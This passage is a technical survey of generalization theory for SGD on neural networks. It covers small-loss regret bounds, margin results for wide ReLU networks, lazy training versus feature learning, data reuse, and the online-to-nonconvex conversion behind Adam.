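The excess in Cao and Gu's bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$ because their proof, like the basic regret proof, replaces every gradient's length with the largest possible one. A proof that keeps the actual lengths gives a rate of $1/n$ when some comparator fits the data almost perfectly.

### Gradients no longer than the loss

Before the regret proof replaces $\|g_t\|$ by $G$, it gives

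$$\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(u)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_{t=1}^T\|g_t\|^2.$$

Take the spam filter with logistic loss and emails of length at most 1. Let $q_t=1/(1+e^{y_t\langle w_t,x_t\rangle})$ be the probability that the filter assigns to the wrong label. The gradient is at most $q_t$ long, and $q_t$ never exceeds the loss, which is the fact behind the width reduction by Chen, Cao and colleagues. Since $q_t$ is also at most 1,

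$$\|g_t\|^2\le q_t^2\le q_t\le f_t(w_t).$$

The reaction term is therefore at most $\eta/2$ times the learner's own total loss. Moving it to the left side gives

$$\left(1-\frac\eta2\right)\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(w_t)\le\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(u)+\frac{D^2}{2\eta}.$$

With $\eta=1$, the learner's total loss is at most $2\sum_tf_t(u)+D^2$. The step size no longer has to shrink as $T$ grows. If a comparator at distance 10 has almost no loss on any email, the learner's total loss stays at about 100 or less however many emails arrive. After 10,000 emails, that is an average of at most about 0.01 per email, compared with 0.1 from the ordinary bound.

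### The general small-loss bound

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, proved a bound of this kind for every non-negative convex loss that is smooth, with $L$ again the smoothness constant. A gradient step of size $1/L$ then lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla f(w)\|^2/(2L)$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so

$$\|\nabla f(w)\|^2\le2L\,f(w).$$

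The reaction term is now at most $\eta L$ times the learner's total loss, and the same rearrangement works for $\eta<1/L$. With the best step size, one pass over $n$ fresh examples gives

$$\mathbb E\,F(\bar w)-F(u)\le\frac{2LD^2}n+D\sqrt{\frac{2L\,F(u)}n},\qquad \eta=\frac{D^2}{LD^2+\sqrt{L^2D^4+2LD^2nF(u)}}.$$

If $F(u)=0$, only the $1/n$ term remains. The bound also applies to the squared loss, which is smooth but not Lipschitz on the whole space.

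The logistic loss has $L=\frac14$ when emails have length at most 1. In the running example, with $D=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $F(u)=0.05$, the bound on the excess falls from 0.1 to 0.021, and the best step size rises from 0.1 to 0.54. The output then misclassifies at most 10 percent of new emails on average, compared with 22 percent under the ordinary bound. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 takes about 35,000 examples instead of a million.

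The better rate requires both smoothness and a small $F(u)$. Srebro and colleagues show the need for smoothness with an example that uses the absolute loss, which is not smooth. In a version of their example, each email contains one of $2n$ words, and the correct score for each word is $\pm1/\sqrt{2n}$, with signs that the learner does not know. A filter of length 1 has zero loss. But $n$ emails reveal at most half of the signs, so the learner's expected loss is at least $1/(2\sqrt{2n})$. Under the squared loss, the same argument gives a lower bound of only $1/(4n)$. Srebro and colleagues also show that when $F(u)$ is positive and the number of parameters can grow with $n$, an excess of order $\sqrt{F(u)/n}$ is unavoidable even for the squared loss.

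The best step size depends on $F(u)$, which the learner does not know. Gao, He and Udell (2026), in *Small Gradient Norm Regret for Online Convex Optimization*, prove that on a bounded set a version of AdaGrad achieves a bound of this type without that knowledge. They also sharpen the bound itself. For smooth convex losses, the gradient inequality has some slack:

$$f_t(w_t)-f_t(u)\le\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle-\frac1{2L}\|g_t-\nabla f_t(u)\|^2.$$

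Keeping the last term replaces the comparator's losses in the bound by its squared gradients:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2(1-\eta L)}\sum_{t=1}^T\|\nabla f_t(u)\|^2\quad\text{for }\eta<\frac1L.$$

For the logistic loss, the squared gradient is at most the square of the loss. If the comparator has a loss of 0.05 on each of 10,000 emails, each squared gradient is at most 0.0025, and the regret bound per email is about 0.006.

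### A margin in the tangent features

*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) applies the logistic-loss argument to the earlier network with one hidden layer, but uses the ReLU activation and doesn't start the units in cancelling pairs.

They assume that a function of the tangent features separates the classes. It has the same form as the comparator functions defined earlier for that network, with directions $c(v)$ of length at most 1, and satisfies

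$$y\;\mathbb E_v\big[\langle c(v),x\rangle\,\mathbf 1(\langle v,x\rangle>0)\big]\ge\gamma>0$$

for almost every example, where the indicator is the slope of the ReLU. The number $\gamma$ is the margin. It cannot exceed $\frac12$, because each unit is active on only half of all inputs. If a linear filter of length 1 already separates the classes with margin $\gamma_0$, using that filter as $c(v)$ for every unit gives $\gamma=\gamma_0/2$.

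Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the target error. Ji and Telgarsky prove that one-pass SGD with a constant step size satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathrm{err}(w_t)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for}\quad n=\widetilde\Theta\left(\frac1{\gamma^2\varepsilon}\right),\qquad m=\Omega\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(1/\varepsilon)^2}{\gamma^8}\right).$$

The theorem bounds the average error over all iterates, so it gives no guarantee for the last one.

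For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $1/\varepsilon$ is 100, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000, and $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ is $10^{28}$. Ji and Telgarsky compare their result with Cao and Gu's theorem, which under a similar margin assumption requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples and $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ hidden units. Ji and Telgarsky's own theorem for full-batch gradient descent requires on the order of $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^2)$ examples because its proof bounds the generalization gap.

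The constants are still large. For $\gamma=0.1$, an average error of 0.01 and 99 percent confidence, the formulas in the proof with $\eta=1$ give about 800 million examples and $1.6\times10^{15}$ hidden units.

### Why the weights barely move

Doubling all the hidden weights of this network doubles its score, so $\langle\nabla h(w;x),w\rangle=h(w;x)$. With this identity, the convexity of the logistic loss $\ell$ in the score gives

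$$f(w_t;z_t)-\ell\big(y_t\langle\nabla h(w_t;x_t),u\rangle\big)\le\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle.$$

This inequality has no near-convexity error. In exchange, the comparator's loss is that of a linear model whose features are the gradients at the current weights, which change during training. For $\eta\le1$, absorbing the squared gradients as before gives

$$\eta\sum_{t=1}^nf(w_t;z_t)+\|w_{n+1}-u\|^2\le\|w_1-u\|^2+2\eta\sum_{t=1}^n\ell\big(y_t\langle\nabla h(w_t;x_t),u\rangle\big).$$

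The comparator moves each unit from its starting weights $v$ by $Ra_rc(v)/\sqrt m$. Its distance from the start is at most $R$, and its linearised score on the correct side grows by about $R\gamma$. With

$$R=\frac4\gamma\left(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}+\ln\frac4\varepsilon\right),$$

its loss on each example is at most $\varepsilon/4$, provided that few hidden units switch on or off during the run. The average loss along the run is then at most $R^2/(\eta n)+\varepsilon/2$, which equals $\varepsilon$ for $n=2R^2/(\eta\varepsilon)$.

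To show that few units switch, let $\bar u=(u-w_1)/R$ be the comparator's direction, which has length at most 1. Each SGD step moves the weights by $\eta q_t$ times the gradient of the score on the correct side, where $q_t$ is again the probability assigned to the wrong label. While the margin holds, each step therefore moves the weights along $\bar u$ by at least $\frac34\gamma\eta q_t$. But the weights can travel at most $(1+\sqrt2)R$ in that direction, because the last inequality keeps them within $\sqrt2R$ of $u$. Hence

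$$\eta\sum_tq_t\le\frac{4(1+\sqrt2)R}{3\gamma}\le\frac{4R}\gamma.$$

The perceptron's mistake bound has a similar proof. Each step moves a unit by at most $\eta q_t/\sqrt m$, so no unit moves further than $4R/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. Cao and Gu's bound on the movement contains a factor $\sqrt n$ because it does not use the fact that $q_t$ shrinks. The bound here depends on $n$ only through the logarithms in $R$.

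At the width the proof requires, $m=4096R^2/\gamma^6$, a unit can move by at most $\gamma^2/16$. It can switch between active and inactive on an input only if its initial score on that input is closer to zero than this. For $\gamma=0.1$, about one unit in 2,000 starts that close, which is too few to destroy the margin.

### From the running loss to new data

The last step bounds the error on new examples. A misclassified example has $q_t\ge\frac12$, so the classification error of $w_t$ is at most twice $Q(w_t)$, the expected value of $q$ on a new example. The $q_t$ lie between 0 and 1, so the earlier Bernstein argument for small losses applies to them. With $\lambda=1$ it gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

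$$\sum_tQ(w_t)\le4\sum_tq_t+4\ln\frac1\delta.$$

Azuma's inequality would add $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ to the average. At $\delta=0.01$, this term falls to 0.01 only after about 92,000 examples, while the Bernstein term $4\ln(1/\delta)/n$ does so after about 1,850. Because the Bernstein term is itself of order $1/n$, the fluctuations do not change the $1/n$ rate.

### How large the margin is

Any finite training set without parallel inputs has a positive margin, whatever its labels, so what matters is how large the margin is. The margin is at most the length of the average of the vectors $y_i\phi(x_i)$, because the smallest of several numbers cannot exceed their average. With random labels these vectors tend to cancel, and in an infinitely wide network the expected squared length of their average is $1/(2n)$. The margin $\gamma$ is therefore at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, which makes $1/\gamma^2$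 at least of order $n$. The theorem would then require at least on the order of $n/\varepsilon$ examples, more than the $n$ available.

Ji and Telgarsky contrast this with the noisy 2-XOR distribution. The first two of the $d$ input coordinates are $(\pm1,0)$ for label $+1$ and $(0,\pm1)$ for label $-1$. The other coordinates are random signs that carry no information about the label, and a common factor scales the input to length 1. No linear classifier can separate the classes, because for any fixed values of the noise coordinates, the two positive points have the same midpoint as the two negative points.

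The tangent features can separate them with a margin of at least $1/(60d)$. If a unit's first weight is larger in size than its second, $c(v)$ points along the first coordinate with the same sign as the first weight. Otherwise it points along the second coordinate with the opposite sign to the second weight. For $d=30$ there are about a billion possible examples, and the bound is about 0.00056, roughly 25 times the margin typically possible if all of them had random labels.

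When $\gamma$ is of order $1/d$, the number of examples needed for a fixed error is of order $d^2$, up to logarithms. Colin Wei and others showed in 2018 that every classifier based on the tangent kernel needs on the order of $d^2$ examples on this distribution, so the dependence on $\gamma$ is the best possible for such classifiers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, trained networks with 128 hidden units on the same distribution by full-batch gradient descent and measured a test error of about $0.15\,d^2/n$.

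The theorem requires far wider networks than that experiment used. Ji and Telgarsky varied $n$ at $d=6$, where the guaranteed margin is $1/360$ and the factor $1/\gamma^8$ in the width condition is about $3\times10^{20}$. Some dependence on the margin is still unavoidable. They prove that when $d\ge20$ and the network has at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$ units, then with probability at least one half the starting features fail to separate even four of the points. This lower bound on the width grows only like $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

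### Squared loss and noisy targets

The margin argument requires the input to determine the label. In regression with noisy targets, even the best predictor has positive loss, so the small-loss bound is again of order $1/\sqrt n$. Proofs of faster rates in this setting use the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel.

In *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, Nitanda and Suzuki (2020) studied one-pass SGD on a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. A penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w-w_1\|^2$ keeps the weights near their starting values, and the algorithm returns the average of the iterates. They assume that the $i$-th eigenvalue of the kernel over the data distribution decays like $i^{-b}$ with $b>1$. A number $r$ between $\frac12$ and 1 measures how strongly the target function concentrates on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.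 At $r=\frac12$, the target only needs to have a finite norm in the kernel's space.

The penalty adds a bias of order $\lambda^{2r}$ to the error. The noise adds about $\lambda^{-1/b}/n$, because roughly $\lambda^{-1/b}$ eigenvalues exceed $\lambda$ and SGD has to estimate one coefficient for each. Setting the two equal gives $\lambda=n^{-b/(2rb+1)}$ and an excess population loss of order

$$n^{-2rb/(2rb+1)}.$$

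No method has a better rate under these assumptions. For $r=1$ and $b=2$, the rate is $n^{-0.8}$, so halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many examples rather than four times as many. The gain is smaller for the ReLU kernel with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in many dimensions, because $b$ is barely above 1 and the exponent lies between about $-\frac12$ and $-\frac23$.

The proof compares SGD on the network with SGD on its linearisation, run on the same examples, and doesn't use regret. It shows that a wide enough network stays arbitrarily close to the linear model. Nitanda and Suzuki state that the required width is exponential in the number of examples.

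### Sharper results for deep networks

For deep ReLU networks trained by one-pass SGD, the bound of Chen, Cao and colleagues gives a $1/n$ rate when the tangent features have a margin, since $R$ is then of order $1/\gamma$ up to logarithms. Full-batch gradient descent is harder to analyze because the proofs must also bound the generalization gap. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) proves a test loss of order $e^{O(H)}/(\gamma^2n)$ after enough steps, for networks with $H$ layers and smooth activations. The width must be at least of order $(1/\gamma)^{6H+4}$, which is $10^{34}$ for five layers and $\gamma=0.1$.

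Li and colleagues replace the exponential dependence on depth with a polynomial one. For deep ReLU networks, they bound the population loss, averaged over the iterates of gradient descent, by order $H^6/(\gamma^2n)$ up to logarithms. They absorb the squared gradients into the loss as above, and they bound the gap with another theorem of Srebro and colleagues, in which the gap shrinks with the training loss. The required width still includes a factor of $n^3H^{16}/\gamma^8$, and they leave the extension to SGD open. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) obtains a $1/n$ rate at a width logarithmic in $n$ for networks that learn a one-dimensional function on each connection instead of a single weight.

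For the squared loss, two 2026 papers by Zhou, Wang and colleagues extend the rate of Nitanda and Suzuki to deep networks and reduce the required width from exponential to polynomial in $n$. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* covers ReLU networks, with a width that is also polynomial in depth. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* covers smooth activations, with constants that grow exponentially with depth. At $r=\frac12$ and the slowest eigenvalue decay, the required width for SGD in the smooth case grows like $n^3$, which is about $2\times10^{14}$ for 60,000 examples before the other factors.

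In both papers, SGD draws examples with replacement from a stored training set, so the online-to-batch argument does not apply. The proofs instead compare the network with gradient descent on the infinitely wide network's kernel. In the smooth case, the random draws add an error of order $\eta$, and a step size that shrinks as $n$ grows keeps this error small.

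## How well the assumptions fit networks trained in practice

The bounds for wide networks assume that the weights stay in a region where the network is nearly linear in them, that some function of the tangent features at initialisation fits the data, and that SGD uses each example once. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tested near-linearity by training ordinary networks alongside their linearisations.

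### Trained networks and their linearisations

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that near-linearity depends on the scale of the output as well as on width. If the score of any smooth model starts at zero and is multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, the weights need to move only a distance of order $1/\alpha$ to change the scaled score by a fixed amount. The non-linear part of the change is of order $\alpha$ times the squared distance, or $1/\alpha$. A large $\alpha$ therefore makes even a narrow network nearly linear throughout training, a regime called lazy training.

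They used this to compare the two regimes on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They widened two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, by a factor of seven or eight and trained each twice, once in the standard way and once with $\alpha=10^7$.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
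| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

In the linearised networks, every ReLU unit was active on the same inputs before and after training. The proofs for ReLU networks require this of all but a small fraction of units. These networks did not fit their training images, although they had more than enough weights to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the poor conditioning of the tangent kernel, whose small eigenvalues make gradient descent very slow.

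Part of the gap therefore comes from optimisation failing, which computing the kernel exactly avoids. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) computed the tangent kernel of infinitely wide convolutional networks and reached 77.4 percent on CIFAR-10. This was about 6 percentage points below the matching finite network, trained without batch normalisation and similar aids. Chizat and colleagues list two other methods with fixed features, which reached 82.3 and 84.2 percent, also below the standard networks.

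The linear model does better on easier or smaller problems. According to *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020), the original tangent-kernel experiments on MNIST showed good agreement between the infinite-width kernel and a fully connected network with 10,000 units per layer. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that, with 10,000 training examples, fully connected networks generally had lower test error in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks tended to do better when their features could change.

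### When the features change

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how long a network has to train before a linear model built on it becomes competitive. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for varying numbers of epochs (passes over the training set), then replaced it with its linearisation at the current weights and trained only the linear model. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched the full 200-epoch run.

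Large steps are not the only reason the full network beats the linear model. The full network still did better when its training continued at a very low learning rate, but only if the switch came in the first few epochs. The tangent kernel changed fastest in those epochs and kept changing slowly afterwards.

This suggests applying the regret argument to later parts of a run. In a one-pass run, the argument can start at any step $s$, since the remaining examples are independent of $w_s$. It then compares the rest of the run with networks near $w_s$, whose tangent features SGD has already adapted to the data. The proof still requires near-convexity around $w_s$, which holds for the one-layer network with a smooth activation but has not been established for trained ReLU networks. This approach would also leave the early epochs unexplained. Fort and colleagues reused their images, so their runs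 don't satisfy the independence condition.

Making a network wider does not keep its features fixed if its output is scaled differently. The one-layer network analysed earlier divides the sum over its units by $\sqrt m$. If it divides by $m$ instead, the bound on the linearisation error becomes

$$\frac{C}{2m}\,\|w-u\|^2.$$

The gradient is now $\sqrt m$ times shorter, so the weights must move a distance of order $R\sqrt m$, rather than $R$, to change the score by the same amount. The error bound is then $CR^2/2$ at every width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large literature on this scaling and describes it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) treats the linear regime as a by-product of particular parametrisations.

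Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, tested the effect of scale when every step uses fresh data, as in the regret theorem. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision transformers with their scores divided by a constant $\gamma$ between $10^{-5}$ and $10^5$, and tuned the step size for each value. At small $\gamma$ the networks behaved like fixed kernels. Test accuracy rose with $\gamma$ and then levelled off, provided training lasted long enough. So in these one-pass runs, the networks that met the near-linearity assumption were less accurate.

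*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes that the lazy regime excludes feature learning, and proposes a definition under which features evolve during training even there. The definition doesn't enlarge the set of functions that the linearised network can represent, and that set determines the comparator's loss in the regret bound.

The assumption fits fine-tuning better, where training starts from a pretrained network and the tangent features already contain what it has learned. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w-w_1\|^2$, where $w_1$ is the pretrained model. For squared loss they prove that after training time $t$ the distance from $w_1$ is at most a constant times

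$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. Without the penalty the bound grows in proportion to $t$. Their bound on the difference between the outputs of the network and its linearisation still grows with time, and too strong a penalty can hurt performance. They also point to earlier experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning did not always stay near-linear.

### A function that SGD learns with fewer examples than any tangent kernel

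*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves a gap in the number of examples needed that does not depend on the choice of kernel, whereas poor accuracy on CIFAR-10 could reflect a badly chosen one. The inputs are uniform on $\{-1,1\}^d$ and the label is $y=-x_1x_2$, a rotated form of the noisy 2-XOR problem. The tangent kernel needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, while SGD on an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer, training both layers on fresh minibatches, needs only $d$ times a power of $\ln d$.

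The kernel needs many examples because its features treat all coordinates alike. Any of the $d(d-1)/2$ products $x_ix_j$ could have determined the label, and a linear model that gives them all equal weight needs about as many examples as there are products, which is about 500,000 for $d=1{,}000$.

SGD avoids this cost because the hidden weights turn toward the two relevant coordinates. The network starts with very small weights, so at first its scores are near zero and the loss pushes every score toward its label with equal strength. A unit with weights $w$ and output weight $a$ then moves, on average, in the direction

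$$a\;\mathbb E\big[y\,\mathbf 1(\langle w,x\rangle>0)\,x\big].$$

Since $x_1^2=1$, the first coordinate of $yx$ is $-x_2$. The average of $x_2$ over the inputs that activate the unit is roughly proportional to $w_2$, so $w_1$ changes in proportion to $-a\,w_2$. By the same argument, $w_2$ changes in proportion to $-a\,w_1$. If $a>0$, the difference $w_1-w_2$ grows exponentially while the sum $w_1+w_2$ shrinks, and the unit ends up pointing along $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, the two patterns with label $+1$. If $a<0$, it turns toward the patterns with label $-1$.

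The gradient on the other coordinates is almost zero, because $yx_j=-x_1x_2x_j$ is a product of three signs and nearly averages out over the unit's active inputs. At the start, $w_1-w_2$ is about $1/\sqrt d$ of the unit's length, so it has to grow by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which takes on the order of $(\ln d)/\eta$ steps. Each minibatch must contain somewhat more than $d$ examples to keep sampling noise smaller than this signal.

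In a second phase, units that have found the right direction acquire larger output weights, which speed up the growth of their hidden weights. A small fraction of such units is enough, and the theorem holds for widths as small as a power of $\ln d$. It guarantees that some iterate has a small population loss when $d$ is large enough. Because of this condition on $d$ and the unspecified power of $\ln d$, we can't use the theorem to determine at which dimension SGD overtakes the kernel.

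Kernel methods need at least on the order of $d^k$ examples to learn polynomials of degree $k$ in a few hidden directions, so a network's potential advantage over them grows with the degree. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) derives a gap that is exponential in $k$ for products of $k$ signs and tests it with $d=30$ and $k=4$. In the same experiments, the network shows no such advantage on smooth targets. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) proves a separation between SGD on a three-layer residual network and arbitrary kernel methods without assumptions about the input distribution.

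A related result limits what fixed features can represent, however many examples there are. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, considered Gaussian inputs and a target that is a single ReLU unit with weights of length $d^3$. They proved that some such unit cannot be approximated to a squared error of $1/50$ by $N$ fixed features with coefficients of size at most $c$ unless

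$$N\,c\ge\frac{e^{c_3d}}{200\,d^4}$$

for a constant $c_3>0$. In the one-layer network there are $md$ tangent features, and their coefficients are at most $R/\sqrt m$, so $Nc$ is at most $Rd\sqrt m$. Either the width or the comparator's radius must therefore grow exponentially with $d$.

The proof adds up about $6d^2$ ReLU units to form a wave that oscillates along a random direction. Such a wave has almost no correlation with any function chosen in advance. If fixed features could efficiently approximate every ReLU unit, they could also approximate the wave, but its near-zero correlation with those features rules this out. The required accuracy is strict because a unit with weights of length $d^3$ can have outputs of that size. Gradient methods that train a single ReLU unit can nevertheless learn such ReLU targets, at least when the unit has no constant term.

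### Fresh and repeated examples

Training an image classifier typically takes many passes over the data. Fort and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and Chizat and colleagues for 70. Language-model pretraining is much closer to one pass. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with an average of 0.44 passes over its largest source, filtered web text, and 3.4 over Wikipedia. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and others found that up to four passes over the same text gave nearly the same loss as training on an equal total amount of new text, but the benefit of further passes eventually vanished.

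The words within a passage depend on each other, but the conversion only requires the passages to be independent, because each passage counts as one example. Duplicates are a more serious problem. In 2021 Katherine Lee and others found a 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text.

If the passages are fresh and the loss is bounded, the martingale bound applies to language models as it does to any other learner, so we can use the losses recorded before each update to estimate how well the models along the run perform on average. Comparing those models with another set of weights still requires a regret bound, which in turn requires near-convexity or a substitute for it.

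In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran, Behnam Neyshabur and Hanie Sedghi measured how much reusing training images matters for image classifiers, in experiments they called the Deep Bootstrap. They needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so they generated about six million similar ones with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled them with a strong classifier. They then compared a network trained on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs (the "Real World") with the same network trained for the same number of steps on 5 million different images, each used once (the "Ideal World").

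The Real World run, which reuses its training data, and the Ideal World run, which sees fresh data at every step, had similar test errors until the Real World network had nearly fit its training set, even though by then its training error was far below its test error. Error here means the probability that the network assigns to wrong labels. The two test errors also stayed close across several architectures, and convolutional networks beat fully connected ones in the Real World largely because they learned faster in the Ideal World. The Real World test error is the Ideal World test error plus the difference between the two, so if that difference is small, a one-pass guarantee would nearly hold for the run that reuses data.

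In the worst case for convex losses, by contrast, a second pass can ruin the output. The Deep Bootstrap experiments don't rule this out for other data or architectures, but recent theory suggests why it may not happen in ordinary training. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies a network with $m$ hidden units trained on one fixed dataset with noisy labels. Its calculation, which relies mostly on an approximation from statistical physics, predicts an early phase in which the network learns the relevant direction in the data and the generalization gap stays negligible. Overfitting starts only after a training time proportional to $m$, so wider networks overfit later. If training continues, the network fits the noise and loses what it has learned, and its test error rises to that of a kernel method with fixed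 features.

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that SGD can reuse each example many times and still reach small population error in a simple case, where the network learns a linear function of Gaussian inputs without label noise. For a relative error of order $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples and $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ single-example steps, up to logarithms. That is about $d/\varepsilon$ passes over the data, or on the order of 10,000 passes for $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. When the weights start very small, every hidden unit turns to point along the target direction or against it. Least squares would solve the same problem directly, so the result explains which weights SGD finds rather than why networks succeed on hard problems.

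### Regret without near-convexity

In 2023 Ashok Cutkosky, Harsh Mehta and Francesco Orabona found a way to use regret bounds that needs neither convexity nor a wide network. Their online-to-nonconvex conversion has the online learner choose the steps instead of the weights. At time $t$ the learner picks a step $v_t$, and the weights move to $w_t=w_{t-1}+v_t$. The algorithm then draws a point uniformly at random on the segment between $w_{t-1}$ and $w_t$ and computes the gradient $g_t$ there on a fresh example. The change in a function along a segment is the integral of its slope, so

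$$\mathbb E\left[F(w_t)-F(w_{t-1})\right]=\mathbb E\,\langle g_t,v_t\rangle.$$

This equality holds for any loss with well-behaved gradients. The learner's linear loss $\langle g_t,v_t\rangle$ therefore equals, on average, the change in the population loss $F$, so a learner with low regret reduces $F$ nearly as much as the best fixed step would have.

Divide the run into blocks of $k$ steps and limit each step to length $r/k$, so that all points in a block lie within distance $r$ of each other. Let $\bar g$ be the average of the population gradients at the $k$ random points in a block. The comparator is the step of length $r/k$ in the direction $-\bar g$. Repeating it $k$ times would give a total linear loss of $-r\|\bar g\|$. Online gradient descent has a regret of at most $rG/\sqrt k$ in the block, and the noise in the gradients adds at most as much again. Hence

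$$\mathbb E[\text{change in }F\text{ over the block}]\le\frac{2rG}{\sqrt k}-r\,\mathbb E\|\bar g\|.$$

The population loss cannot fall by more than $\Delta=F(w_0)-\inf F$ in total. Summing over the $n/k$ blocks and choosing the best $k$ shows that, for a randomly chosen block,

$$\mathbb E\|\bar g\|\le\frac{k\Delta}{rn}+\frac{2G}{\sqrt k}=3\left(\frac{G^2\Delta}{rn}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $G=1$, $r=1$, $\Delta=0.69$ and 10,000 examples, the best block length is about 590, which gives a bound of 0.12. Reducing the bound to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/(r\varepsilon^3)$ examples, and Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona proved that no algorithm can do better in general.

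The bound applies to an average of gradients at nearby points because a single gradient may never be small near a kink. For the loss $|w|$, the slope is $1$ or $-1$ everywhere except at the minimum, but the slopes at $0.1$ and $-0.1$ average to zero.

The conversion covers networks whose weights move far from their starting values, but it only shows that SGD-like methods reach a region where the loss is nearly flat on average. It doesn't bound the population loss relative to a good network. A small gradient would be enough for such a bound if the loss were convex in the weights, but a neural network can have a zero gradient at a poor point, as the model that outputs $ab$ does at $(0,0)$.

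The conversion also helps to explain Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks. In 2024 Kwangjun Ahn and others showed that Adam's steps are those of a known online learner. For each weight, with $g_s$ now denoting that weight's gradient, the learner's next step is

$$v_{t+1}=-\alpha\,\frac{\sum_{s\le t}\beta^{t-s}g_s}{\sqrt{\sum_{s\le t}\beta^{2(t-s)}g_s^2}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale of the steps and $\beta<1$ makes old gradients count less. Without the discounting, this is the rule that rescales the whole gradient history, which Orabona and Pál used to avoid the failure of decreasing steps. The discounting replaces the blocks, because the best step changes as the weights move. The numerator is Adam's momentum, and the denominator adapts to the size of each weight's gradients.

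The match is exact only if Adam's second discount factor is the square of the first, but the defaults are usually 0.9 and 0.999. Ahn and Cutkosky later proved that a version of Adam that clips its steps and returns an exponentially weighted average of the weights finds nearly stationary points at the best possible rate. Their analysis depends on the momentum and the discounting, while many earlier analyses of Adam gave only rates that plain SGD also achieves.
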